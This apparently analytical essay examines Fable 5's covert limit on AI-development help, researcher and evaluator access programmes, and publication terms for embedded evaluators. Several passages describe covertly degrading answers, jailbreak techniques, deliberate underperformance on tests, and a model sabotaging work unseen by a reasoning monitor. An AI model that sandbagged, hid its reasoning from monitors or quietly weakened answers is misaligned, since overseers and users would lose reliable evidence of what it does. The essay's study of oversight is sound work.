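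The Fable 5 limit was a fairly shallow secret to readers of page 13, who knew that it existed and roughly what it covered, though not exactly what counted as "frontier LLM development". It was a deep secret to people who had read only the launch post. Most AI researchers soon heard about the limit, so it became a shallow secret to nearly all of them without Anthropic revealing anything more.

Thompson and Pozen were writing about governments, and a company owes its customers less than a state owes its citizens. A programmer who dislikes Anthropic's policy can get help with her code from another company's model, but a researcher studying Fable 5 has no such substitute. Switching also doesn't guarantee different terms, since Anthropic says that a ban on building competing models is standard in the industry.

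Thompson's idea has a more basic problem when applied to research. A driver who knows about unmarked police cars can obey the speed limit everywhere and lose nothing she was entitled to, but a researcher who knows about a covert limit has no similar option, because she needs to know which of her results it affected. Making the policy public holds the provider accountable but leaves her data as unreliable as before.

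In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5 produced a version of this objection on a different subject. Anthropic lets businesses give Claude another name and persona, and argues that this isn't deceptive because it publishes the rules for doing so. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 which parts of its guidelines it endorsed least, 82% of the responses criticised this argument. One objection was that "honesty-to-the-system is not honesty-to-the-person", since most users have never read the published rules. A model's output is no authority on ethics, but the objection applies equally well to page 13.

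### Refusing to help and pretending to help

A patient whose pharmacist refuses to fill her prescription knows she doesn't have her medicine and can go elsewhere. If the pharmacist secretly gives her half the dose instead, she may stay ill, and her doctor may conclude that the drug doesn't work and prescribe something worse. The secret half dose does more harm than the refusal, even though it provides more medicine, because the patient and her doctor are making decisions based on false information.

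A provider faces the same choice. It can refuse openly, which withholds help, or it can present a weakened answer as the model's best effort, which also misleads the user about how good the answer is and what the model can do. A researcher might abandon a sound method because Fable 5 wrote poor code for it, or publish a paper concluding that the model is bad at designing training systems. Her readers would be misled too, though they never used Fable 5 or accepted its terms.

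Limiting a model's help misleads people when the affected answers aren't labeled. Anthropic could have kept the same steering vector and added a line to each affected answer saying that it had limited the model's help. Users would probably have complained about the quality, but researchers could have set those answers aside. An open refusal can also mislead if the provider gives a false reason for it, such as a technical fault.

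One reply is that every provider already limits its models in ways that users can't see. For example, training teaches a model to avoid sexual or violent material, and its developers may not know everything else that training has suppressed. If these hidden limits are acceptable, objecting to a steering vector may seem inconsistent.

Researchers can measure the effects of training more reliably than those of a limit like Fable 5's, which switched on for some requests and off for others. Training changes the model itself, so a tester who asks the same question under the same settings tests the same model as everyone else, and her results describe it. If a provider trained its model to do AI research badly, it would limit what the public could have, but an independent test would correctly report that the model was bad at AI research. With the Fable 5 limit, a tester could measure the model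 accurately on one set of tasks and be wrong about the next.

### The best case for a covert limit

When a filter visibly blocks requests, an attacker can see immediately whether each one got through. The LessWrong post cites boundary-point jailbreaking, a UK AISI method that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and uses the classifier's decisions to guide the next attempt. An attacker can automate this against a visible filter. If the filter only makes answers slightly worse, with no other sign that it is there, she has to judge the quality of each answer before she knows whether her rewording worked.

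An attacker may need far more requests to detect a covert limit than a visible block. Suppose she wants to test 100 wordings of a forbidden request. If the provider blocks requests visibly, she needs about 100 requests. If it covertly lowers the model's success rate from 80% to 60%, she needs around 80 tasks per wording, or 8,000 in all.

This would slow down a casual attacker but would hardly hinder a rival company. Fable 5 costs $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output, so a task with 20,000 tokens of input and 5,000 of output costs 45 cents, and the 8,000 tasks cost $3,600. An organisation on the scale of the Alibaba operation that Anthropic described could easily afford that, but a doctoral student who wanted to know whether the limit had spoiled her experiment probably couldn't. One commenter on the LessWrong post made the same complaint about who bears the burden,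 and predicted that Chinese laboratories would learn to recognise the weakened answers within hours. Another doubted this, because an outsider who has never seen Fable 5's full ability in AI research has nothing to compare the answers with. That would make the test harder, though a laboratory could still compare the answers to one wording with the answers to another.

Anthropic also claimed that secrecy allowed a narrower filter. Suppose that out of 10,000 legitimate requests about AI, a covert filter would wrongly weaken 30 and a visible one would wrongly block 300. The covert filter affects far fewer requests, but the visible one may still be better for research. Researchers can send the 300 blocked requests to another model or leave them out of the results. With the covert filter, they can't tell which 30 answers were weakened, so they have reason to doubt all 10,000.

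Visible mistakes are also easier to correct. The day after the launch, Understanding AI's writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was downgraded to Opus 4.8. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer. Anthropic may have fixed this without any outside complaint, but users can report only the errors they can see. With a covert filter, Anthropic would have had to find its own mistakes, and outsiders couldn't have noticed if it gradually extended the filter to more topics.

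There is also some evidence that visible filters can improve. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 with a cyber filter that hands requests over to Opus 4.8 less often than Fable 5's does, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus* in The Batch. This doesn't show that the AI-development filter has improved, but it weakens the argument that a provider must choose permanently between a hidden filter and a clumsy one.

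Anthropic chose open fallback for biology and hacking, where the possible harm is greatest. The LessWrong post calls this choice puzzling. If silence makes a safeguard stronger, Anthropic should have wanted it most in those areas. Perhaps it already had better classifiers for them. It may also have considered that a hospital could ask Fable 5 to check its network, get a deliberately poor answer, and leave a serious flaw in place because it believed a leading model had found nothing. That danger counts against covert limits in any field where people rely on the answers.

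### Fraud checks and hidden moderation

Other industries use covert controls, and people generally accept some of them. A bank doesn't tell customers which patterns make it suspect fraud. British and American law generally forbids a bank from telling a customer that it has reported them for suspected money laundering. Social media companies sometimes hide a spammer's posts from other users without telling the spammer, who would otherwise open a new account.

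The bank's secrecy is narrower than Anthropic's was. Customers can see when a bank blocks a payment, and the bank doesn't send part of the money and report that it sent all of it. When a bank secretly reports a customer, it tells a public authority, so someone outside the bank knows. Banks also act on evidence about a particular account, whereas Anthropic's safeguards acted on the subject of a request, even though most people who ask about training AI models are not stealing anything.

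Hidden moderation is closer to the Fable 5 case and more controversial. European Union law requires online platforms to give users reasons for most restrictions on their posts, including demotion, with an exception for deceptive high-volume commercial content. This exception seems sensible, because a person whose posts are hidden by mistake needs to know in order to appeal, whereas notifying a spam network mainly helps the network. But hidden moderation mostly affects how many people see a post, while a weakened answer can end up in someone's software or published research.

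These comparisons support a small exception for AI providers. Suppose Anthropic has strong evidence that a group of accounts is fraudulent and is collecting answers to train a rival model. Secretly giving those accounts poor answers for a few weeks while it investigates might be justified, as a police sting can be. A provider should have to show that its evidence is about the accounts themselves and not just the subject they ask about, and an outsider should be able to review the decision. Even then, the provider would need a good reason not to close the accounts instead.

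### Designs between silence and full notice

**Delayed notice.** A provider could wait, say, 30 days before telling users that it had weakened an answer. An attacker who needs ten rounds of trial and error would then take about ten months instead of an afternoon, although she could try thousands of wordings in each round. A researcher would learn which results to discard before she published, but she might have spent a month building on bad code, so the delay suits benchmarks better than everyday work. Anthropic already stores Fable 5 data for 30 days, so it could probably send such notices without storing much more.

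Publishing the share of affected requests in each field would be easy and would reveal little to attackers. If a provider reported that its limit had affected 2% of requests about training infrastructure and none of 100,000 requests about interpretability, an interpretability researcher could use the model with some confidence. An infrastructure researcher would know that about 2% of her answers might be weak, but not which ones. Anthropic's single figure of 0.03% was too coarse to help either researcher.

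**Registration with an auditor.** A provider could describe each covert limit to an independent auditor, who would check its scope, its error rate and whether it had grown. This would address the fear that a limit will spread unnoticed. In Pozen's terms, it would also make the secret less deep, because a different sort of person would know it. The auditor's general approval wouldn't correct a particular dataset, but the auditor could also help researchers find the affected data. Before publishing, a researcher would submit the identifiers of her requests and learn which ones the limit had affected. The auditor would have to restrict this service to verified institutions and cap the number of checks, or attackers would use it to probe the filter.

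**Exemptions for vetted researchers.** The provider could promise some researchers that the limit will never apply to them. The limit wouldn't affect their results, and they could measure how strong it is by comparing the answers they get with the public model's, which other outsiders can barely do. But their results would describe a version of the model that the public doesn't get, and they would have to say so when they published. People outside the scheme, including students and independent researchers with no institution to vouch for them, would have the same doubts as before.

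An auditor or an exemption could make a covert limit tolerable in the rare cases where a provider can show that a visible one would fail. Anthropic couldn't show that in June 2026. It replaced its covert limit with a visible one within days, and the drawback it predicted was more false positives.

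## Which researchers get deeper access, and on what terms?

Researchers who need more than an ordinary account offers usually have to ask the provider. They can apply for free API credits, join a trusted-access programme that relaxes some filters, test a model under contract before its release, or work for a government institute that has its own agreement with the provider.

*External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), supported by the Mozilla Foundation, compared how six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, gave outside researchers access. It found that the developers themselves decided whom to admit, so they could favour research that matched their own priorities or posed little commercial threat. By late 2026 government testers and security professionals had gained a good deal of access, but university researchers had gained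 much less.

### Free credits

According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, researchers at universities, research organisations and nonprofits can apply for up to $1,000 in API credits to study responsible deployment, risks and social effects. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) describes a similar grant, also normally $1,000, for safety and alignment topics the company considers high priority. Both grants cover only publicly available models, and recipients must still obey the usage policy.

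At Fable 5's prices, $1,000 pays for about 2,200 tasks that each use 20,000 tokens of input and 5,000 of output. That is plenty for many benchmarks, but far fewer than the 13,000 tasks needed to detect the covert restriction in the earlier example, which affected one task in ten.

Researchers who apply to OpenAI for credits now seem to wait longer than they did in 2024, when Harrington and Vermeulen put the review time at four to six weeks. OpenAI reviews applications once a quarter and issues credits to successful applicants four to six weeks after that, so someone who applies in early July may not get credits until November. Anthropic still decides monthly, but it receives thousands of applications and doesn't reply to the people it rejects. It has a separate form for requesting access to some retired models at the normal price, which could help researchers repeat old studies.

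OpenAI has a separate programme for scientists who want to use its models in their work. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026) reports that it will start with 10,000 people at a limited number of universities. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* says applicants must be faculty members or postdoctoral researchers who have published in the past three years. The fields it lists are all in science, engineering, computing and mathematics. A doctoral student studying whether ChatGPT misleads voters would be ineligible because she is neither a faculty member nor a postdoctoral researcher, and her field would probably exclude her too.

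### Looser filters for cyber and biology

Security professionals can get models that block fewer of their requests. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* replaced a single level of access with three tiers, called Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. Defense Access covers work such as incident response, malware analysis and checking reported vulnerabilities, and independent researchers can apply for it. Red Team Access covers authorised attacks on a client's systems. Every tier includes recent Mythos models, whereas in June Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of vetted partners.

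Anthropic's usage policy still applies in full to verified users. In an earlier version of the programme, Anthropic could adjust the blocks on work with legitimate defensive uses, such as exploiting a vulnerability. Applicants couldn't use the ordinary form to unlock activities that are almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware.

OpenAI launched its equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added more tiers, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports. The programme is now called Daybreak. Most companies start with Daybreak Blue, which is for defending their own systems. Daybreak Red requires separate approval and makes an organisation eligible for a specialised model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. Users may work only on systems they own, operate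 or have permission to test. Individuals must be adults and secure their accounts with a physical key. OpenAI considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely.

These programmes are for people who use a model to protect networks, and they are less suited to people who study the model itself. A verified user gets a version that differs from both the public product and the model without safeguards, so a researcher who publishes a score from Defense Access should name the tier.

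Biologists have fewer options. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it announced a special-access programme for vetted life scientists. Those with strong biosafety and security controls would get detailed answers to sensitive questions, though the model would still try to refuse anything directly related to weapons. Anthropic (2026) offers free API credits for scientific projects, particularly in biology, but a classifier can still block a question from a virologist who has them.

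### Testing before release

Contracted evaluators can access models that the public can't. Anthropic reserves its unreleased models for a very limited number of testing partnerships, which are separate from its credit programme. Most contracted evaluators are specialists. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) gives the examples of Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly pursue their own goals; METR, which measures how well models carry out substantial general tasks; and Irregular, which tests models' hacking skills.

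In 2024, Harrington and Vermeulen found that developers mostly invited outsiders to test risks they were already worried about, such as biological weapons, and expected strict confidentiality. There is still disagreement over what evaluators may publish, including evaluators who now work inside the laboratories.

Governments' access has grown the most since then. In early 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released models without letting UK AISI test them first. Developers complained that the institute hadn't explained its tests, and reportedly feared setting a precedent for other countries. UK AISI assessed 30 models in the two years to the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have also given UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, several versions of their safeguard classifiers and details of known weaknesses, according to Charnock and colleagues.

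University researchers can't apply for the access an institute has, and the institutes don't study every question those researchers might have. In 2025 the US government refocused CAISI on national security, so CAISI is unlikely to examine, for example, whether a chatbot gives worse career advice to women.

Bug bounties are open to more people, but they pay for a narrow kind of result. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a method that consistently gets past a model's safety measures on many topics, and let participants attack an unreleased system. Anthropic also takes reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. The 2025 bounty wouldn't pay a researcher who spent a month on it and found that the safeguards held, even though that finding is useful.

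### Three levels of access for evaluators

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, so that companies and evaluators can describe their arrangements in the same terms. Each level combines access to the model, information about it and time to test it.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries, raw reasoning, versions from different stages of training, a version without refusal training, and classifiers that can be turned off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control over sampling, log probabilities and the classifiers' responses | Activations, gradients, custom training goals and the classifiers themselves |
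| Information | System prompt, broad facts about training data, performance of safeguards, and the company's statements about its own tests | Tool configurations, sampling settings and detailed test methods | Breakdown of training data, full test reports and transcripts, filter thresholds and rules for staff access |
| Time | At least 20 working days | No more than AL1 requires | More than 20 working days |
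| Suited to | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in ability | Very large jumps, or release decisions that depend on the result |

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new model can break into a company's network. At AL1, she can have the version without refusal training attack a simulated network. If it gets in, she has her answer, but if it fails, she can't tell whether a little extra training would have made it succeed.

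At AL2 she can fine-tune the model on a few hundred solved exercises and test it again to estimate what a customer with fine-tuning access might achieve. If the model still fails, it may lack the ability, or it may be deliberately performing badly because it has recognised a test. At AL3 she can look for signs of deliberate underperformance by training a probe on the model's activations, but finding none doesn't rule it out. Even with AL3 access, she can't determine how dangerous the model will be a year after release, when users have connected it to tools that didn't exist during her test.

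How long researchers have access matters as much as which tools they get. External evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a full test takes three working days, an evaluator with five days can't repeat it if something breaks. With 20 days, she can run it six times. Better tools can make up for some lost time, but an evaluator who lacks a tool can't always get around that by working longer.

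Charnock and colleagues argue that companies could offer AL2 now with little security risk. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model, so the case for AL3 depends mostly on experiments with open models.

A single label still doesn't show what an evaluator received in each dimension. A company may give her deep access to a model but little information and only a week, and Charnock and colleagues accept that the levels needn't match across these three dimensions. Hurel and colleagues use the same labels but define them differently, putting the system prompt and raw reasoning at AL2, whereas Charnock and colleagues include both at AL1. Until everyone uses the same definitions, an evaluator should list what she received in each dimension as well as giving the level.

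### Which access creates which risk?

Hurel and colleagues wrote their framework for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with support from Google. They drew on 39 experts, including evaluators and staff from AI companies. Their matrix rates how much each kind of access helps cause each kind of harm. A "high" rating means an attack would be significantly harder without that access, "medium" means the access helps but isn't the main route, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly.

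| What the evaluator can do | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query the model | Jailbreaks | Model theft, weaponisation, stolen logins, lingering access | Reconstruction, accidental leaks |
| Read its internals | Model theft, accidental leaks | Reconstruction, jailbreaks, weaponisation, stolen logins | |
| Change its internals | Tampering, jailbreaks, weaponisation, lingering access | Model theft, accidental leaks, stolen logins | |
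| See its configuration | | Jailbreaks, accidental leaks, stolen logins, lingering access | Tampering |
| See training data | Reconstruction, accidental leaks | Tampering, weaponisation, stolen logins | Jailbreaks |
| See test data and results | Accidental leaks | Reconstruction, jailbreaks, stolen logins | Tampering, weaponisation |
| Use its tools and software environment | Lingering access | Jailbreaks | |
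| Reach the computers that run it | Stolen logins, lingering access | Model theft, tampering, weaponisation, accidental leaks | Reconstruction, jailbreaks |

Reconstruction means learning enough about how a company trained its model to build a similar one. Lingering access means an evaluator's account still works after the agreement ends. This can lead to harm even if the evaluator intends none, because a criminal who steals her password gets whatever access she has.

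The ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. They also don't compare an evaluator with an ordinary customer. Querying a model gets a high rating for jailbreaks, but any customer can query a public model, so that rating is no reason to refuse a university this access. The matrix is more useful for access that customers don't have. Changing a model's internals has the most high ratings, because an attacker could remove its safeguards or plant a hidden trigger that affects every later user.

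Hurel and colleagues propose guarding against theft with protected computing environments that let an evaluator work with the weights but not export them. They would address stolen logins with hardware keys and a security assessment before the company grants access, and lingering access with accounts that expire automatically. Companies would also vet evaluators and review what they ask the model. Contracts would require evaluators to report breaches and dangerous discoveries quickly, and could protect good-faith researchers from liability.

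Some of these measures make research harder. If accounts expire on a fixed date, nobody can repeat a test later without a new agreement. Logging an evaluator's queries also lets the developer learn her test questions. An independent body could hold the logs and open them only after a suspected breach, which would give the developer most of the security benefit without showing it the test.

### Researchers without a contract

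Most people who test AI models for safety problems have no agreement with the developer. To find out whether a model will help with something harmful, they have to ask it for harmful things, which the usage policy forbids. A company that monitors its accounts may not be able to tell these researchers from criminals. Suppose a safety researcher sends 1,000 prompts, 900 of which break the rules, while a criminal hides ten harmful requests among 990 harmless ones. A system that flags accounts by their rate of violations will flag the researcher first.

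Shayne Longpre and colleagues examined this problem in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* in March 2024. Harrington and Vermeulen, who built on that work, report that enforcement rates seemed fairly low, but that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts used for public-interest research. Midjourney gave no refunds when it closed several paid accounts belonging to people who were testing whether its image generator copied protected works.

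Researchers may also face legal action. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to use a computer without authorisation or beyond what the owner has authorised, and lets companies sue for losses. Social media companies have used it to threaten researchers who collected data automatically. The US Department of Justice has promised not to prosecute people who do only good-faith security research, but this doesn't stop a company from suing. Someone who shows that a chatbot gives racist answers may also struggle to prove that her work was security research.

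Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour for researchers who test a company's models in good faith and follow established rules for reporting flaws. The company would promise not to sue them (the legal part) or suspend their accounts for that work (the technical part). Independent reviewers, such as universities, could vouch for researchers in advance, so the company wouldn't choose who scrutinises it. Hundreds of people signed an open letter calling for such a safe harbour.

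Companies have adopted some of the proposed legal protections. By August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had an explicit safe harbour for good-faith security research, but Harrington and Vermeulen couldn't tell whether any of the six developers extended one to safety research.

Companies have made less progress on the technical half. OpenAI tells researchers who think it has suspended them by mistake to appeal. Anthropic directs people who study jailbreaks to its bug bounty. It can exempt a researcher from its usage policy, but only if she already collaborates closely with an employee, who has to start the approval process for her. The exemption shows that Anthropic can mark an account as belonging to a legitimate tester. Companies did something similar in 2023 at DEF CON, a hacking conference, when they supplied versions of their APIs that didn't ban people for inappropriate prompts.

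A full technical safe harbour would carry some risk, because a criminal could pose as a researcher. But it would only protect the account from being banned, and the model's filters could stay on. An impostor would then get only what an ordinary customer could get before a ban.

### When the researcher is a rival

At the end of July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access to Claude. WIRED reported on 1 August that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models on coding, writing and safety. Anthropic's spokesperson said OpenAI's technical staff had also been using Anthropic's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5, in breach of terms of service that ban building competing products.

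OpenAI replied that testing other companies' systems was standard in the industry, both to measure progress and to improve safety. It called the decision disappointing, since Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Anthropic said it would continue to give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, but it didn't explain to WIRED how the exception would work.

Both accounts could be true, since OpenAI could have been running ordinary safety tests while its engineers used Claude to help write a competing product. The exception is sensible in principle but hard to apply, because a score that shows where Claude is safer than GPT-5 also shows OpenAI what to improve. Anthropic can judge a test's purpose only from the queries and what OpenAI tells it.

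The companies did cooperate on safety. That summer each tested the other's public models for signs of misalignment, with some external safeguards relaxed, and both published their findings in late August. OpenAI could offer Anthropic the same access in return, which a university can't do. Some of the best access therefore went to a direct competitor, while an academic who wanted to run similar tests had to apply for $1,000 in credits and follow the usage policy.

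### Who gets left out, and when selection is fair

A provider that chooses its own examiners can avoid awkward questions without openly rejecting anyone. If it funds only research on its own priorities, it will learn less about other topics. Developers' donations can have the same effect. In 2024 OpenAI donated $1.25 million in credits to a US government scheme for research on safety, evaluations and social effects, but researchers couldn't study model safety with the credits Anthropic donated.

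Foreign researchers have fewer ways to get access. Neither company gives credits to people in countries where it doesn't offer its API, and the US government scheme served only researchers based in the United States. Some people in excluded countries turn to unofficial resellers, which give less reliable results. Small groups may also struggle with the security assessments that Hurel and colleagues recommend, since a two-person charity can't protect its computers as well as a government institute can.

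Employees have deeper access than outside researchers because they can use models that the company hasn't released, examine their internals and, presumably, work without the public filters, including the one on frontier AI development. Anthropic's new cyber tiers narrow this gap for security professionals, but there is no similar public route for researchers who study models' internals. The gap will probably widen if companies keep stronger models in-house for longer or filter more subjects. Insiders could then use the best models to speed up their own research, while outsiders would be checking older or more restricted ones.

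Companies still have good reasons to be selective. An evaluator with a model that never refuses could use it to plan a real cyberattack. Trusted recipients can lose control of what they receive. In February 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Companies also have few staff to supervise outside researchers.

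These reasons justify checking people's identities and limiting how many get access, but they don't justify choosing among trustworthy applicants by research topic. Suppose 2,000 people apply to test an unfiltered model and two of them want to misuse it. If the company picks 20 at random, the chance that at least one misuser gets access is about 2%. If it first runs checks that catch nine in ten bad applicants, the chance falls to about 0.2%. Neither figure depends on whether the other applicants want to study biological weapons, political bias or the company's own safety claims.

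Outside experts could judge the proposals, since a lottery would waste some places on weak projects. Harrington and Vermeulen recommend that governments set up an independent programme to decide which researchers get access. The company would still need a veto for security reasons, but it should have to explain those reasons to the programme. Otherwise it could use the veto to keep out its critics. Free credits need much less caution, because they only provide access that paying customers can already get.

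## Who decides what an outside evaluator may publish?

An embedded evaluator sees more of an AI company than any other outsider, and in return she promises to keep some of it secret. The company needs that promise because she may learn how it trains its models, but other people need her to publish enough for them to judge whether those models are safe. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated with several evaluators over who should decide what the evaluators publish.

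Evaluators had accepted limits on publication before any of them worked inside a laboratory. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes an arrangement in which evaluators could publish independently after the company had reviewed the text and possibly removed confidential passages. Reuters has seen a contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. How restrictive such a clause is depends on who decides what counts as confidential.

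### From promises to terms

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". In mid-October, however, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators published. Its two anonymous sources said the companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic's position with some evaluators seemed to have changed by 8 October.

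Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

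The replies and the sources' account don't entirely conflict. A company can leave an evaluator's conclusions unchanged and still control which evidence she publishes to support them. The sources may also have been describing an opening position that the companies expected to give up.

METR proposed its own terms on 14 October, asking developers to allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes another METR proposal from that month, under which evaluators would ideally get the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

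Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day. Reuters reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR is the only organization in the highest of three tiers, which, unlike the AL1 to AL3 access levels, also determine who may publish.

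| | First tier | Second tier | Third tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Narrow investigations of agreed topics | More information | Close to an employee's |
| Does Anthropic have to approve publication? | Yes | No | No |
| Redaction | Anthropic can withhold approval of the report | Anthropic can require redactions | Anthropic can require redactions in narrowly defined categories |
| Can the evaluator publicly contest a redaction? | No such right announced | Yes | Yes, without revealing the withheld information |
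| Evaluator named so far | SecureBio | None | METR |

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. A trial period is reasonable for an organisation that has never handled an AI lab's secrets, but it gives newcomers a reason to soften their criticism. SecureBio knows that Anthropic will read its review before deciding whether to expand its access and freedom to publish.

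Reuters reports that even METR can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. UA.News, relaying a TechCrunch article, says Anthropic may ask METR to remove the same three things from its reports. Both could be right, since someone who works on a company's internal systems will probably come across some details of a model's design. METR can publicly dispute a removal, but it can't tell readers whether a document it never saw would have changed its conclusions.

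Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison is too favorable to Anthropic in one respect, because a bank can't choose or dismiss its inspectors. But METR has more freedom to publish than bank inspectors do, since most of what the inspectors find stays confidential.

By 5 November, METR had published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, one on misalignment in high-stakes settings and one on automated research. METR had also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports before it got the new access, so these reviews don't test the main promise that METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's incidents and practices.

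### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise to give assessors some of the internal resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training). OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord.

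Apollo will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developers. It will assess four claims: that training didn't encourage such subversion, that demanding tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Under the terms quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will publish two reports covering its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

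The rules for interviews are stricter. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo must send any follow-up on confidential information through OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). Apollo can publish information from the interviews only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

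Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for a weekend to speed up training. OpenAI declines to attest to this, and the logs for that weekend fall outside the period Apollo has agreed to study. Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to attest to something and that the refusal weakens one of its conclusions, but its readers won't learn that anyone switched off a monitor.

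METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment that METR proposed. The two have also provisionally agreed on an assessment of OpenAI's monitoring systems, but haven't settled its scope.

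Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In a longer assessment planned for early 2027, Transluce would also get information on how test results affect decisions to release a model.

Goodfire will use its interpretability tools to monitor training runs and help correct unwanted behaviour. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it shouldn't count as an outside assessment of the company.

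Critics compared these agreements with the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September. thezvi points out that the projects are short, that the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that OpenAI often gets to approve each member of an evaluator's team.

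Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also saw the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and had asked colleagues why the auditors needed to negotiate at all. According to thezvi, OpenAI said it dismissed the three for improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. They have their own quarrel with the company, but they were closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, so they know what outside investigators have to ask for.

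Apollo called its pilot an ambitious first step towards broader access and disclosure. Apollo's terms are better than a veto, and it can tell readers about most of the limits it works under. OpenAI's agreements fall short mainly because they limit how much evaluators can see and whom they can talk to.

### When the secret is also the evidence

People can disagree in good faith about a redaction because the same fact may be valuable to a rival and essential for judging risk. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

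METR's October 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report lists a model's similarity to earlier generations as one kind of evidence Anthropic cited. It is reassuring when a new model closely resembles one that people have used safely for a year. But to show how close the resemblance is, a company has to explain what it changed, which competitors would also like to know.

An evaluator can sometimes read confidential evidence and vouch for it. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it saw five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR tried to indicate where non-public evidence informed its conclusions, so that readers would know which ones they have to take on trust.

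The choice of rule matters most when the company and the evaluator disagree. In a hypothetical case, an evaluator tests a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning to catch sabotage. She plants 40 sabotage attempts, and the monitor misses 12. In all 12, the model planned the sabotage with a new design feature that lets it reason without writing anything down. The company's next model will rely more on this feature. In her draft, she reports the score and the cause, and warns that the monitor will probably get worse. The company wants the cause removed because a rival could copy the feature.

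If the company has a veto, it can refuse to approve the report until the evaluator deletes the whole passage. She may agree, since otherwise she can publish nothing. The final version might state that the monitor caught most attempts and that the company is working on improvements. Readers would learn almost nothing from this, because she could have written the same sentence about a monitor that missed one attempt in 40.

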